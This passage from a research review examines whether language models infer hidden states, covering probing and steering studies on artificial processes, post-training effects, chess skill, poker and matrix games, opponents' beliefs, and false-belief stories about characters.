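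In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the posterior could be decoded from the activations with a high $R^2$, but replacing all the activations at the last position with those from another text didn't produce the right predictions. In the last layer, this replacement makes the model predict what it would have predicted after the other text. If those predictions are also wrong, the model isn't using the posterior well even though it can be decoded, which would fit the model's poor performance on the task.

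Even accurate probes of very simple networks can mislead. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) re-examined the network that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3 and found that probes can decode the posterior well along directions that fail intervention tests.

### Searching for posteriors in natural text

Long streams of artificial symbols are unlike anything people write. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for posteriors in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text, without choosing the hidden variables in advance.

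Posteriors over three states lie in a triangle, so Levinson searched for triangles in the activations. The first step was to sort the 16,384 directions of a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 into groups whose members lie in the same few dimensions. Levinson then used another network to try to fit a triangle, or its equivalent with more corners, to each group's contribution to the activations. The fit gives every token coordinates that show how close it is to each corner. On a transformer trained on five simultaneous artificial processes, the method found all five, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61.

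In Gemma-2-9B, 13 groups looked promising. However, a triangle can also appear when three features are simply active in three different kinds of text, with no mixing of probabilities. Levinson therefore tested whether a token's coordinates predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. They did for five of the 13 groups, either near the corners or in the interior of the triangle. For comparison, Levinson assembled random groups of features. Three of these also looked like triangles, but none passed the test, going by the reported values. (One caption mentions a random group that passed, which the values contradict.)

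This comparison is weak because it includes only three random groups. If the five passes had been scattered at random over all 16 groups, all five would have fallen outside the three random groups about 29% of the time. The test also compares several coordinates with one feature, so passing it may only mean that a few features together are more informative than any one alone.

The best candidate was a group that seems to track grammatical person. One corner matches text about other people or things, another matches first-person text, and the third matches text that addresses the reader. Pushing the activations towards a corner produced the intended kind of text in 42% of cases, the highest score of any group. But one of the random groups scored 36%, and the language model judging the samples could hardly recognise the third corner even in unsteered text.

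For this group, the coordinates were better than a single feature near the corners but worse in the interior, where a reader unsure between two states would be. Grammatical person also isn't very hidden, since words like "I" and "you" usually indicate it. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would take natural text with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

The group with the most consistent predictive advantage, both near the corners and in the interior, had no clear meaning. It may track something real that is hard to describe, or combine several unrelated distinctions. The search is a reasonable first attempt, but it hasn't yet found a posterior that anyone can check.

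### What later training does to the posterior

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which is further training on example answers or rewards after text prediction. Post-training may not require everything the model learned about hidden states. Li and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes for this information. Post-training can erase it, reroute decisions so they no longer depend on it, or rescale it so that it accounts for less of the variation in the activations but still affects decisions.

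The experiment used artificial processes with two hidden variables. At certain points the network has to choose an answer, and the reward depends only on the first variable. Several answers are equally correct, and before post-training the network's preference among them depends on the second variable.

One common form of post-training rewards good answers while penalising the network for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is called an anchor. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the original probabilities of the answers, $q(a)$ is the expected reward for answer $a$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the anchor, the best policy is

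$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{q(a)/\beta}.$$

Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier. If the network originally gave one answer three times the probability of the other after a certain text, that ratio should be the same after training. The ratio therefore still depends on the second hidden variable, even though no reward does.

Small transformers behaved largely as this formula predicts. Training on example answers has no such protection. After this training, the part of the second variable that affects the next symbol was still 98% as decodable as before, but its influence on decisions had fallen to 15%. When trained with rewards but no anchor, the networks tended to settle on one answer regardless of the second variable's value, although a probe could still recover that value.

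Erasure was rare. It took 50,000 training steps with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights. It affected only information that neither the rewards nor the next symbol depended on. In other cases, the second variable's share of the variation in the activations fell as much as a thousandfold, but most of the information about it could still be decoded.

Many researchers fit probes with a penalty on large weights, which can make a probe miss information that is only faintly present in the activations. When Li and colleagues shrank the relevant part of the activations to 3% of its size, a probe without the penalty still had an $R^2$ of 0.95, but the $R^2$ of a probe with the penalty dropped to 0.14.

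The results for pretrained language models are more limited. Li and colleagues compared three Qwen models before and after their developers post-trained them. When the prompt contained artificial streams of symbols, the peak $R^2$ for the posterior changed by at most 0.05, and steering still affected the predictions. For the part of the posterior that makes no difference to the next symbol, the change was at most 0.06, except for three larger changes in the smallest model.

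They also trained two Qwen base models with rewards of their own. An anchor again brought the models' preferences among equally good answers back to the original ones, though this took thousands of steps in one run with a weak anchor. Without an anchor, the preferences became ten to twenty times stronger in log-odds, whereas in the small transformers they had usually collapsed. Li and colleagues don't know why the results differed.

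These numbers are weak evidence about chatbots that talk to people, because the models were small, came from one family and read artificial symbols. But the experiments give a reason to be careful with negative results from chatbots. If a chatbot's answers don't reflect something about the writer, the model may never have inferred it, or it may have inferred it and learned not to act on it.

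## Games with hidden cards, strategies and skill

Games fall between artificial languages and ordinary text. People or programs choose the moves for reasons that a list of moves leaves out, but there is usually a record of the hidden state. For example, a chess website stores its players' ratings, and a program that deals cards stores each player's hand. Researchers can therefore compare a network's estimate with the truth, although they can't always calculate what an ideal reader would have concluded from the moves.

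### From the board to the player

The board game Othello is the simplest case, because a list of moves completely determines the board without showing it. Two players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version without any games that began with C4, one of the four possible first moves. This version's error rate on the missing games was only 0.02%, so it can't have memorised them.

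A probe with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong, which makes it unlikely that the probe had learned Othello by itself. In 2025, other researchers repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

Othello tests whether a network computes something that the text doesn't state, but not whether it can weigh incomplete evidence, because the moves fully determine the board.

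Chess games can test whether a model represents both the board, which the moves determine, and the players' skill, which the moves only partly reveal. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The text contained only moves, not the players' ratings, which another chess network, Maia-2, receives as input. The average rating in the dataset was 1,690 on the Elo scale, where higher numbers mean stronger players.

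Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained networks of the same sizes.

Leaving out the players in between makes this task easier, and most of the games were in the range from 1550 to 1900. When the probe estimated the rating itself, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

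The comparison with untrained networks shows that training made skill easier to decode, but not that the network estimates skill. Strong and weak players may have reached different kinds of positions by turn 25, and the trained networks represent positions well enough that a linear probe on the larger trained network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. A probe for skill might therefore be detecting positions typical of strong players. Predicting the ratings from the board alone would have been a useful further comparison.

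Karvonen's interventions are more informative. He averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations while it played. Subtracting it should make the network play worse. These are the win rates against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win:

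| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops in performance are weaker evidence than the gains, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, while improving its play by accident is much harder. Karvonen did check, however, that over 98% of the network's moves remained legal. The gains were small from the normal starting position, perhaps because the network already played about as well as it could, but large when games started after 20 random moves.

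The likely reason is that random moves look like the moves of very weak players. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. No weak player had made those moves, so the network seems to have wrongly represented the players as weak and then predicted bad moves for them. Such a mistake is good evidence of representation, for the same reason as the bluff in the earlier poker example. The probe's result alone would be weaker evidence, because it had only two possible outputs and neither was correct. But adding the skill direction also restored much of the network's playing strength.

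Yudkowsky anticipated this case in his argument about mistakes. To predict a weak player's next move, a network has to estimate roughly how weak the player is, and it may be able to play better than its predictions suggest.

### Winning chances are not an opponent's cards

In poker, the hidden state matters more directly because each player's decisions depend on private cards. Kamel and colleagues generated over two million hands of Texas Hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and all players share up to five face-up cards. Six programs played each hand, with randomly chosen settings such as how often to bluff or raise. The researchers then trained a transformer with GPT-2's architecture on the records.

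The format of these records has a line for the private cards dealt to each player and another for the cards shown at the end. Kamel and colleagues mention masking the other players' cards only in the data for one probe, so the training text probably revealed everyone's cards. A network trained on such text can read an opponent's cards there, so it doesn't need to infer them from the bets.

The first target was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A probe with a hidden layer identified it with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe with about 80%. Like the Othello board, the rank can be computed entirely from the text, but it is easier to compute than the board.

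The other target was the player's chance of winning, which the researchers estimated by simulation. For this test they hid all private cards except those of one player. The probe's predictions correlated with the simulated chances at 0.59, accounting for roughly a third of the variation. Predictions were most accurate in the first few layers and less accurate in later ones. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information about the input that doesn't help predict the next token.

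A simpler explanation is that the probe itself learned much of what it appeared to find in the network. The activations after one layer are still close to a record of the visible cards, and a probe with a hidden layer can learn that high cards and pairs tend to win. For the skill of chess players, by contrast, accuracy was highest in the last layer, as one would expect if the network has to compute it. Running the same probe on an untrained network, or on the cards themselves, would help decide between these explanations. Kamel and colleagues report neither comparison, and they didn't intervene on the activations.

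Even a perfect estimate of the winning chance wouldn't show that the network had inferred an opponent's hand. Someone who holds two aces can estimate their chances by repeatedly dealing the unseen cards at random, ignoring how anyone bets. A network that inferred hands from bets would lower its estimate when a cautious player makes a large raise, but an overall correlation doesn't show whether the network does this.

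In their theoretical appendix, Kamel and colleagues describe probing for the hands opponents might hold and editing the decoded beliefs. They do neither in their experiments and leave extracting these beliefs to future work, so their claim that a good predictor must carry the full posterior remains untested in their own network.

### Decoded beliefs and verbal reports

Sobotka and colleagues looked for representations of an opponent's card and four other variables in three openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These models had been trained on general text and then trained further, but not on these particular games. Besides the small poker game and The Chameleon, the models played repeated matrix games, in which two players choose A or B at the same time and a table gives the points for each combination.

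In the matrix games, one probe estimated how often the opponent plays each move, and another estimated the game's equilibrium. The payoffs determine the equilibrium, so it is hidden only in the sense that the Othello board is. In The Chameleon, the probes predicted the secret word and the identity of the chameleon. In all five tasks, the probes did better than random guessing and always giving the most common answer. Verbal reports were sometimes barely better than always giving the most common answer, and they beat the probes only on the secret word.

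It would be easy to conclude that the models know more than they can put into words. But the comparison favours the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled games, while the models had to answer without seeing any. Suppose an opponent has played A in both rounds so far. The obvious estimate is that it always plays A. However, the researchers drew each opponent's probability of playing A evenly from the range between 0 and 1, and with that prior the best estimate is

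$$\frac{2 + 1}{2 + 2} = 75\%.$$

A probe can learn this correction from its labels, but the prompt doesn't include any information about how the researchers chose the opponents. A model that answers 100% may therefore have interpreted the history as well as the probe did.

The models also had to answer immediately. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, gave much more accurate reports in almost all tasks. Outsiders don't have access to these two models' activations, so they can't test whether a probe would still have been more accurate than the reports.

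Post-training doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the matrix games with versions of two smaller Qwen models that had not been instruction-tuned, and the decoded beliefs were again more accurate than the verbal ones in most cases.

The comparison with a predictor that works from the raw payoffs and moves, described at the start, remains the best evidence that Llama computes some of these variables itself. Another check measured how many bits it takes to transmit the opponents' types to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to train the probe. Activations from layer 40 of Llama cut this number by almost half, while those from the early layers did not reduce it. This fits a network that works out the type gradually across its layers. The poker network that Kamel and colleagues trained showed a different pattern.

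### More steps, less accuracy

Sobotka and colleagues also varied how much a model has to work out to tell which of two types an opponent is. In the simplest version, the prompt gives each type's probability of playing A, so the model only has to compare these probabilities with the opponent's past moves. Probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time.

In a harder version, rounds are either red or blue, and each type has a separate probability for each colour. Accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gives only a payoff table for each type, so the model has to work out the equilibrium for both tables before comparing the equilibria with the opponent's moves. Accuracy either stayed about the same or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. A probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline, so the limits of a linear probe alone don't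 explain it.

Harder inference isn't the only possible reason for a decline, because the amount of evidence also changes. The sample prompts give a sense of how much:

| Version | How often each type plays A | What an ideal reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities given | 28% or 63% | the right type 92% of the time after 15 rounds |
| Separate probabilities by colour | blue: 50% or 80%; red: 82% or 5% | one A in a red round multiplies the odds of the first type by 16 |
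| Payoff tables only | 51% or 70% | the right type 78% of the time after 15 rounds |

In these examples, the version with coloured rounds provides stronger evidence than the simplest version. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on it when they could reason first, so the drop in the smaller models looks like a real failure to combine the steps. Sobotka and colleagues give the same explanation. The low accuracy with payoff tables is harder to interpret because even an ideal reader would often be wrong.

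The models' play followed a different pattern. When the prompts for every version included payoffs, Llama chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94% of the time in the hardest version, more often than in the simplest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may choose moves directly from the history and the payoffs, without representing the opponent's type.

That is possible, but in the sample prompt for this version, both moves are equally good against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, so the model's choice would not be evidence of what it had inferred.

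### Drifting away from Bayes' rule

A model could reach a reasonable estimate without updating it correctly after each move. To test the updates, Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in the decoded log-odds with $\Lambda$, the change that Bayes' rule requires. In the earlier example, where one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, each A should raise the log-odds of the second type by $\log 2.25$, or about 0.81.

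Calculating $\Lambda$ for poker requires knowing how likely an opponent is to make each bet with each possible card. The opponents were language models too, so the researchers gave them each card in turn and recorded the probability of the bet. Human players are hard to study this way because nobody can replay a person's decision with a different card.

In the matrix games, the decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount early on but too little later. The correlation with $\Lambda$ fell below half of its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Verbal beliefs started out further from Bayes' rule and also got worse.

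Part of the drift may come from the probes. An ideal reader's log-odds can keep growing as evidence accumulates, while a linear probe's output is limited by the size of the activations. This limit can't explain the drift in verbal reports, which also appeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though more slowly.

The way Llama stores the history may be another cause. The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest for a probe to learn to decode, and the middle ones were the hardest. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, all its moves are equally informative, so a model that makes little use of the middle ones loses evidence.

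### Using an estimate to choose a move

Steering had the weak effects described earlier. In poker, gpt-oss 20B was the model on which steering did no better than chance. Steering also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use the same crude readout that had been less accurate than verbal reports on the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the effects were weak because the models may make poor use of a good estimate, or because their choices may depend on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures.

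They therefore ran another test without changing the activations. For each matrix game, they calculated the payoff from always choosing the best reply to the decoded belief. This was higher than the payoff from the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, replying to the decoded belief achieved 96% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy would bring. Llama's own play covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play.

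The 95% is less damning than it looks, because it counts gains of any size. A model that gives the worse move even a small probability will, on average, do slightly worse than a rule that never chooses it. (The researchers report that the conclusion also holds if the model always plays its most probable move.)

Treating the lost points as a failure to use beliefs is also a problem, because a player can choose correctly in many of the games without any belief about the opponent. In the sample prompt, move B earns 9.6 points if the opponent plays A and 7.9 if the opponent plays B, while move A earns only 4.2 and 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew all the payoffs at random from the same range, so one move should be better in both cases in about half of the games.

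Some of the bad choices came simply from a bias toward the letter A. When the best move was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it was much less likely to choose B when B was best. The bias remained when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias and changed the models' play considerably, but it didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

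GPT-5.4 mini came close to using its stated beliefs well in games with two moves, where always choosing the best reply to those beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games. With three moves, this rose to 28.1%. The clearest finding is that a model can play badly even when a good estimate is available in its activations. It is uncertain how much of the bad play comes from not using that estimate.

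### Opponents with beliefs of their own

What an opponent expects the model to do is a belief, unlike a card or a rating. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) studied such beliefs in a game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite.

The main opponents were programs that calculate the probability that the model will choose 1 and act on that probability. The simplest only learns how often the model chooses each option. More advanced ones assume that the model is also learning about them. The programs store these probabilities, so the researchers know exactly what each opponent believes before every round.

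GPT-5.4 was given records of 24 matches and asked to report the opponent's belief and predict the next move. It wasn't told which program it faced or how that program learned. Its belief reports had a mean squared error of 0.027 (a typical error of about 16 percentage points), compared with 0.013 (about 11 points) for always answering 50%.

This is a poor result, but always answering 50% was hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 11 points from 50%. Reports that rose and fell with the true beliefs could still do worse than a constant 50% if they exaggerated the changes.

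The histories contained more usable evidence than GPT-5.4 extracted. Xie and colleagues trained a predictor on other matches, and it estimated the opponents' next-move probabilities from the same observations with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. This predictor had the advantage of training on the same kinds of opponents.

GPT-5.4 could also do the calculations when it knew the rules. When the researchers gave it the opponents' exact update rules on six matches and let it carry its own results forward, its probabilities for the next move were within 0.001 of the true values in 96% of cases. So its main difficulty was working out how an unfamiliar opponent learns.

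In another test, with 54 decisions from six matches, the researchers told GPT-5.4 what the opponent believed. It chose the best move 96.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% when it had only its own estimate. Beliefs from the wrong matches led to worse choices than the correct ones, so the content of the beliefs mattered, not just the presence of a number.

Using a supplied belief takes little reasoning in this game. If the opponent is the seeker and expects a 1, it will probably choose 1, so the hider should choose 0. The improvement doesn't show that GPT-5.4 represents opponents' beliefs when nobody supplies them. Xie and colleagues didn't probe any activations, so they can't rule out that the model had a better estimate than it reported.

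Their experiments with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, show why winning is weak evidence that a player tracks beliefs. Before extra training, the model lost an average of 13.5 points per match as the seeker against the most advanced of these opponents. After training on past games labelled with the best moves, it gained an average of 2.3 points. A closely related version also played better after training, but it was still much worse at predicting opponents' moves than a constant guess of 50%, with an error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

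Another version learned from the opponents' true move probabilities and predicted them well, but only when the prompt described the opponent. Without the description, its error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced that error by about a third compared with the same amount of training that always included it. The model could learn to infer more from the history when its training required it.

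### Learning from rewards instead of text

Training on wins and losses gives a network a different incentive to track hidden cards. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained such a network to play a two-player version of Indian rummy, in which each player tries to arrange 13 cards into sets and sequences. Players draw either an unseen card or the top card of a face-up pile, then discard one face up. The network was trained without any text prediction, first by imitating a stronger program and then by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to good results more likely.

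Mohan trained a linear probe to read the opponent's hand from the network's activations and compared it with card counting, which treats every card not known to be elsewhere as equally likely to be in that hand. The 13 cards the probe rated most likely included 47.2% of the opponent's hand (about 6.1 cards), compared with 37.3% (4.8 cards) for card counting. The difference was smaller in the chance of ranking a card in the opponent's hand above one that isn't, which was 0.744 for the probe and 0.710 for card counting.

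The network's input includes a list of the cards that the opponent has taken from the face-up pile, which card counting ignores. This list could explain the result that Mohan takes as evidence that the network models the opponent's hidden hand. A score of 37.3% corresponds to about 35 candidate cards. Someone who remembers three cards that the opponent picked up and still holds, and guesses the other ten from the remaining 32, would also find about 6.1 cards without inferring anything hidden. A probe trained directly on the network's input would show whether the network adds more than this.

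Another difference is that text prediction rewards any information that improves predictions of either player's moves, whereas reinforcement rewards the rummy network only for information that helps it win. The network could ignore a card that strongly affects the opponent's next move if the card made no difference to its own best choice.

### What the training data revealed

The studies also differ in whether a network could have learned the hidden state by seeing it:

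| Study | Hidden variable | What the network learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Othello board | moves, which determine the board |
| Karvonen | chess players' skill | moves without ratings |
| Kamel and colleagues | chance of winning at poker | bets and, probably, every player's cards |
| Sobotka and colleagues | strategies, cards, secret words and roles | general text and further training, not these games |
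| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | opponents' beliefs | general training, not these matches |
| Mohan | opponent's rummy hand | its own cards, public moves and rewards |

Chess provides the cleanest test of learning from text alone. The ratings were used only to label data for the probe and to select games for the intervention, so training rewarded the network for estimating skill only to the extent that this improved its move predictions.

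The general-purpose models are harder to judge, because their training text may well have included poker records that show the players' cards. Such records would teach a model how people tend to bet with good and bad cards, which is the knowledge needed to infer a hidden card from the bets, but they wouldn't reveal the cards in a newly dealt hand. Revealed cards undermine a test only when they appear in the record the model is given, since it can then copy the answer.

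## Beliefs of characters in stories

A story usually describes what its characters see and do, which makes their beliefs easier to infer than an author's or those of a poker opponent, whose record shows only bets. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on stories, one of which goes roughly as follows. David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the reader has to supply the next word.

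A false-belief task uses a story in which a character misses a change in the world, and tests whether the reader tracks the character's outdated belief. Psychologists have used such stories since the 1980s to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong.

| Event | Does David see it? | Where the wine is | Where David thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| David stores the wine | yes | garage | garage |
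| Marta moves the wine | no | fridge | garage |
| David comes home | yes | fridge | garage |

The story never mentions what is in the last column, but the other columns determine it. If $s_t$ is the wine's location after event $t$ and $b_t$ is where David thinks it is, then

$$b_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if David sees where the wine is,} \\ b_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Counting how often each place is mentioned doesn't help, because the garage and the fridge each appear twice. In other versions, David is present when Marta moves the wine. The researchers also varied which place the story mentions first and last.

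The rule assumes that David remembers where he put the wine and that Marta hasn't messaged him about it. Readers accept this because a writer would normally mention such a message. They can therefore infer David's belief with near certainty, and it is hidden in nearly the same sense as the Othello board.

Readers usually aren't told what an author has seen, so they have to infer the author's beliefs from the author's words. Those words also depend on the author's desires, as in the earlier example of the person walking towards or away from the tea. BigToM, a collection of short stories with two-option questions, can be used to compare inferring beliefs from what a character has seen with inferring them from what the character does. In scores listed by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), GPT-4 identified false beliefs 98% of the time when the story described what a character had or hadn't seen. When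 it had to infer them from the character's actions, its accuracy was 53%, about the same as guessing.

### Is exposure to language enough?

Some psychologists think that children learn about other minds partly by hearing people talk about them. Language models can be used to test how much of this ability can be learned from language alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2023), Trott and four colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each and gave them to people and to a version of GPT-3. The model's predictions depended on what a character had seen, but less than people's answers did. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, so nobody can repeat the test on it.

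The 2026 study repeated the test with 41 openly available models. For the wine story, the researchers calculated

$$\log P(\text{garage}) - \log P(\text{fridge}),$$

which is positive when the model considers the garage more likely. They counted a model as sensitive if this number depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. Fourteen models, or 34%, passed. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 human participants.

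Trott and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities could fully account for people's answers. They predicted each answer from a model's log-odds, then added whether the character had seen the move as a second predictor. This improved the predictions for all 41 models, so none of them captured everything that affected people's answers.

The 34% figure depends a lot on which models were in the sample. Small effects are hard to detect with only 12 scenarios, and models with ten times as many parameters were about eight percentage points more accurate. Seven larger models, tested separately, were all sensitive, though they were no more accurate than the best of the 41. All the models had to choose a word without reasoning first. The results are decent evidence that language statistics don't fully explain the human ability, especially since these models were trained on far more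 text than a person ever reads. They are weaker evidence about what larger models can learn from text.

The wording had a smaller effect, which was equally strong in people and models. Both were more likely to choose the old location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". People often use "thinks" when they doubt what someone believes, and a model could learn this from the word alone, but it has to keep track of the scene to learn that David's absence matters.

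A model can also get David's belief wrong because it has lost track of the wine. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) controls for this by asking about the character who moved the object, in this case Marta. She always knows where the wine is, so a model that gets her belief wrong has a more basic problem than difficulty with false beliefs. Accuracy on the original false-belief question rose with model size in the OLMo 2 family.

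### The transparent container

In another kind of false-belief task, a container holds ice cream but is labeled "jam". Anna finds it, reads the label and is delighted. The reader has to decide which food she loves eating. The answer is jam, because she can't see inside the container.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, so she must be delighted by the ice cream, but GPT-3.5 still gave jam a probability of 95%. Another team tested this change on a larger set of stories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8% of the time, far below chance. Ullman's results suggested that the models were matching familiar stories rather than reasoning about what Anna knew.

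In a 2025 study, Sclar and colleagues searched automatically for difficult stories by varying how characters enter, leave, talk and move objects. On the stories they found, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was never right. The search selected stories that models get wrong, so these results don't indicate how often a model would fail on ordinary ones. People also make mistakes on altered tasks. In a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, adults did relatively badly on the version with a transparent container.

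Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which step the models were missing. They made small additions to the story, each of which spelled out one inference:

| Version of the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
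| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

A poor model of the physical world explains only some of the errors in the table. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes many of them to this, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside made no difference. Most of its failures were in inferring that someone who looks at ice cream through a transparent wall knows that it is ice cream. Pi and colleagues point out that such inferences are part of understanding other minds.

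The most successful addition also comes close to stating what Anna knows, so GPT-4 only has to infer what she likes from her knowledge and her delight. It did this well even though the new stories were no closer to the familiar ones than Ullman's were, which is evidence against pure pattern matching. But the tests used 2023 versions of the models and limited their answers to 30 tokens.

### Newer models

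GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, are much better at using beliefs, but they still make mistakes about who knows what. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions, rather than use conversation, to lead other agents to hold particular true or false beliefs. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants, but changes of context affected it more than them.

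In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list what every character in a story believes. The 895 stories included hints, persuasion and social blunders as well as false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81% of ordinary questions about the stories correctly but scored only 62% on the lists, a score that combines how many of the expected beliefs a model lists with how many of its listed beliefs match them. Models were better at extracting facts about the world than the beliefs of particular characters. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but still said a character knew about an event that happened in the character's absence.

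The exact scores are unreliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. Listing every belief is also hard, and many people would leave some out. But the error about the absent character is real, and a test with only questions about where someone will look would miss it. Stronger models released since then may well make fewer of these errors.

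### Two points of view in one network

Zhu and colleagues looked for characters' beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. They followed the story with a statement and trained one probe to predict whether Noor would believe it and another to predict whether a reader who knows everything would.

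| Statement about the pitcher | Noor saw the swap | Noor missed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| It contains almond milk | true for both | true for the reader only |
| It contains oat milk | false for both | true for Noor only |

Many attention heads could be used to predict what an all-knowing reader would believe. For the character Noor's belief, most heads gave predictions no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers gave over 80% accuracy.

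Noor's belief depends on both whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. If the activations encoded each fact separately, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, or 75%. Probe accuracy above 80% on some heads therefore suggests that the network had already partly combined the two facts. However, the margin is small, and these heads were the best of many.

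Zhu and colleagues then steered the model's activations while it answered questions about such stories. Random directions and the direction for the character's view alone had almost no effect. Steering towards "true for the character, false for the reader", a direction that separated the two views, raised accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

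Steering raised the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right from 31% to 58%. The researchers steered in the same direction whether or not the character had seen the change, so the steering gave the model no information about which version it was processing. Mistral must already have represented the difference without using it in its answers. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, steering may simply have made outdated answers more likely, since performance on false beliefs improved but the share of stories with both versions right only went from 37% to 38%.

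Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families. Probes could usually decode the all-knowing reader's view from the first layers but the character's view only from the middle layers, which makes sense if the network has to compute the character's view. Probes were more accurate on larger models and on models with further training. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the original probes hadn't simply memorised the stories, though this control can't rule out every shortcut in the stories' wording.

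The researchers also tested four changes to the prompt. Adding ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story could be expected to interfere. Specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story, or revealing the character's initial belief, should have helped. The probes for characters' beliefs were sensitive to such changes, and an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), reports that they were sensitive even to changes that should have helped. A robust representation of what a character believes shouldn't depend on how the prompt introduces the statement, but a less accurate probe doesn't prove that the information is gone.

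### How a model finds the right drink

Probes can establish that a belief is decodable without explaining how a model arrives at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose that Bob pours beer into a bottle, Carla then pours coffee into a cup, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model appears to work as follows:

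1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Researchers call these marks ordering IDs. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup, which serve as an address. Next to them it stores the ID of the drink, "second drink".
3. When it reads the question, it copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the last token. Attention matches them with the address and retrieves "second drink".
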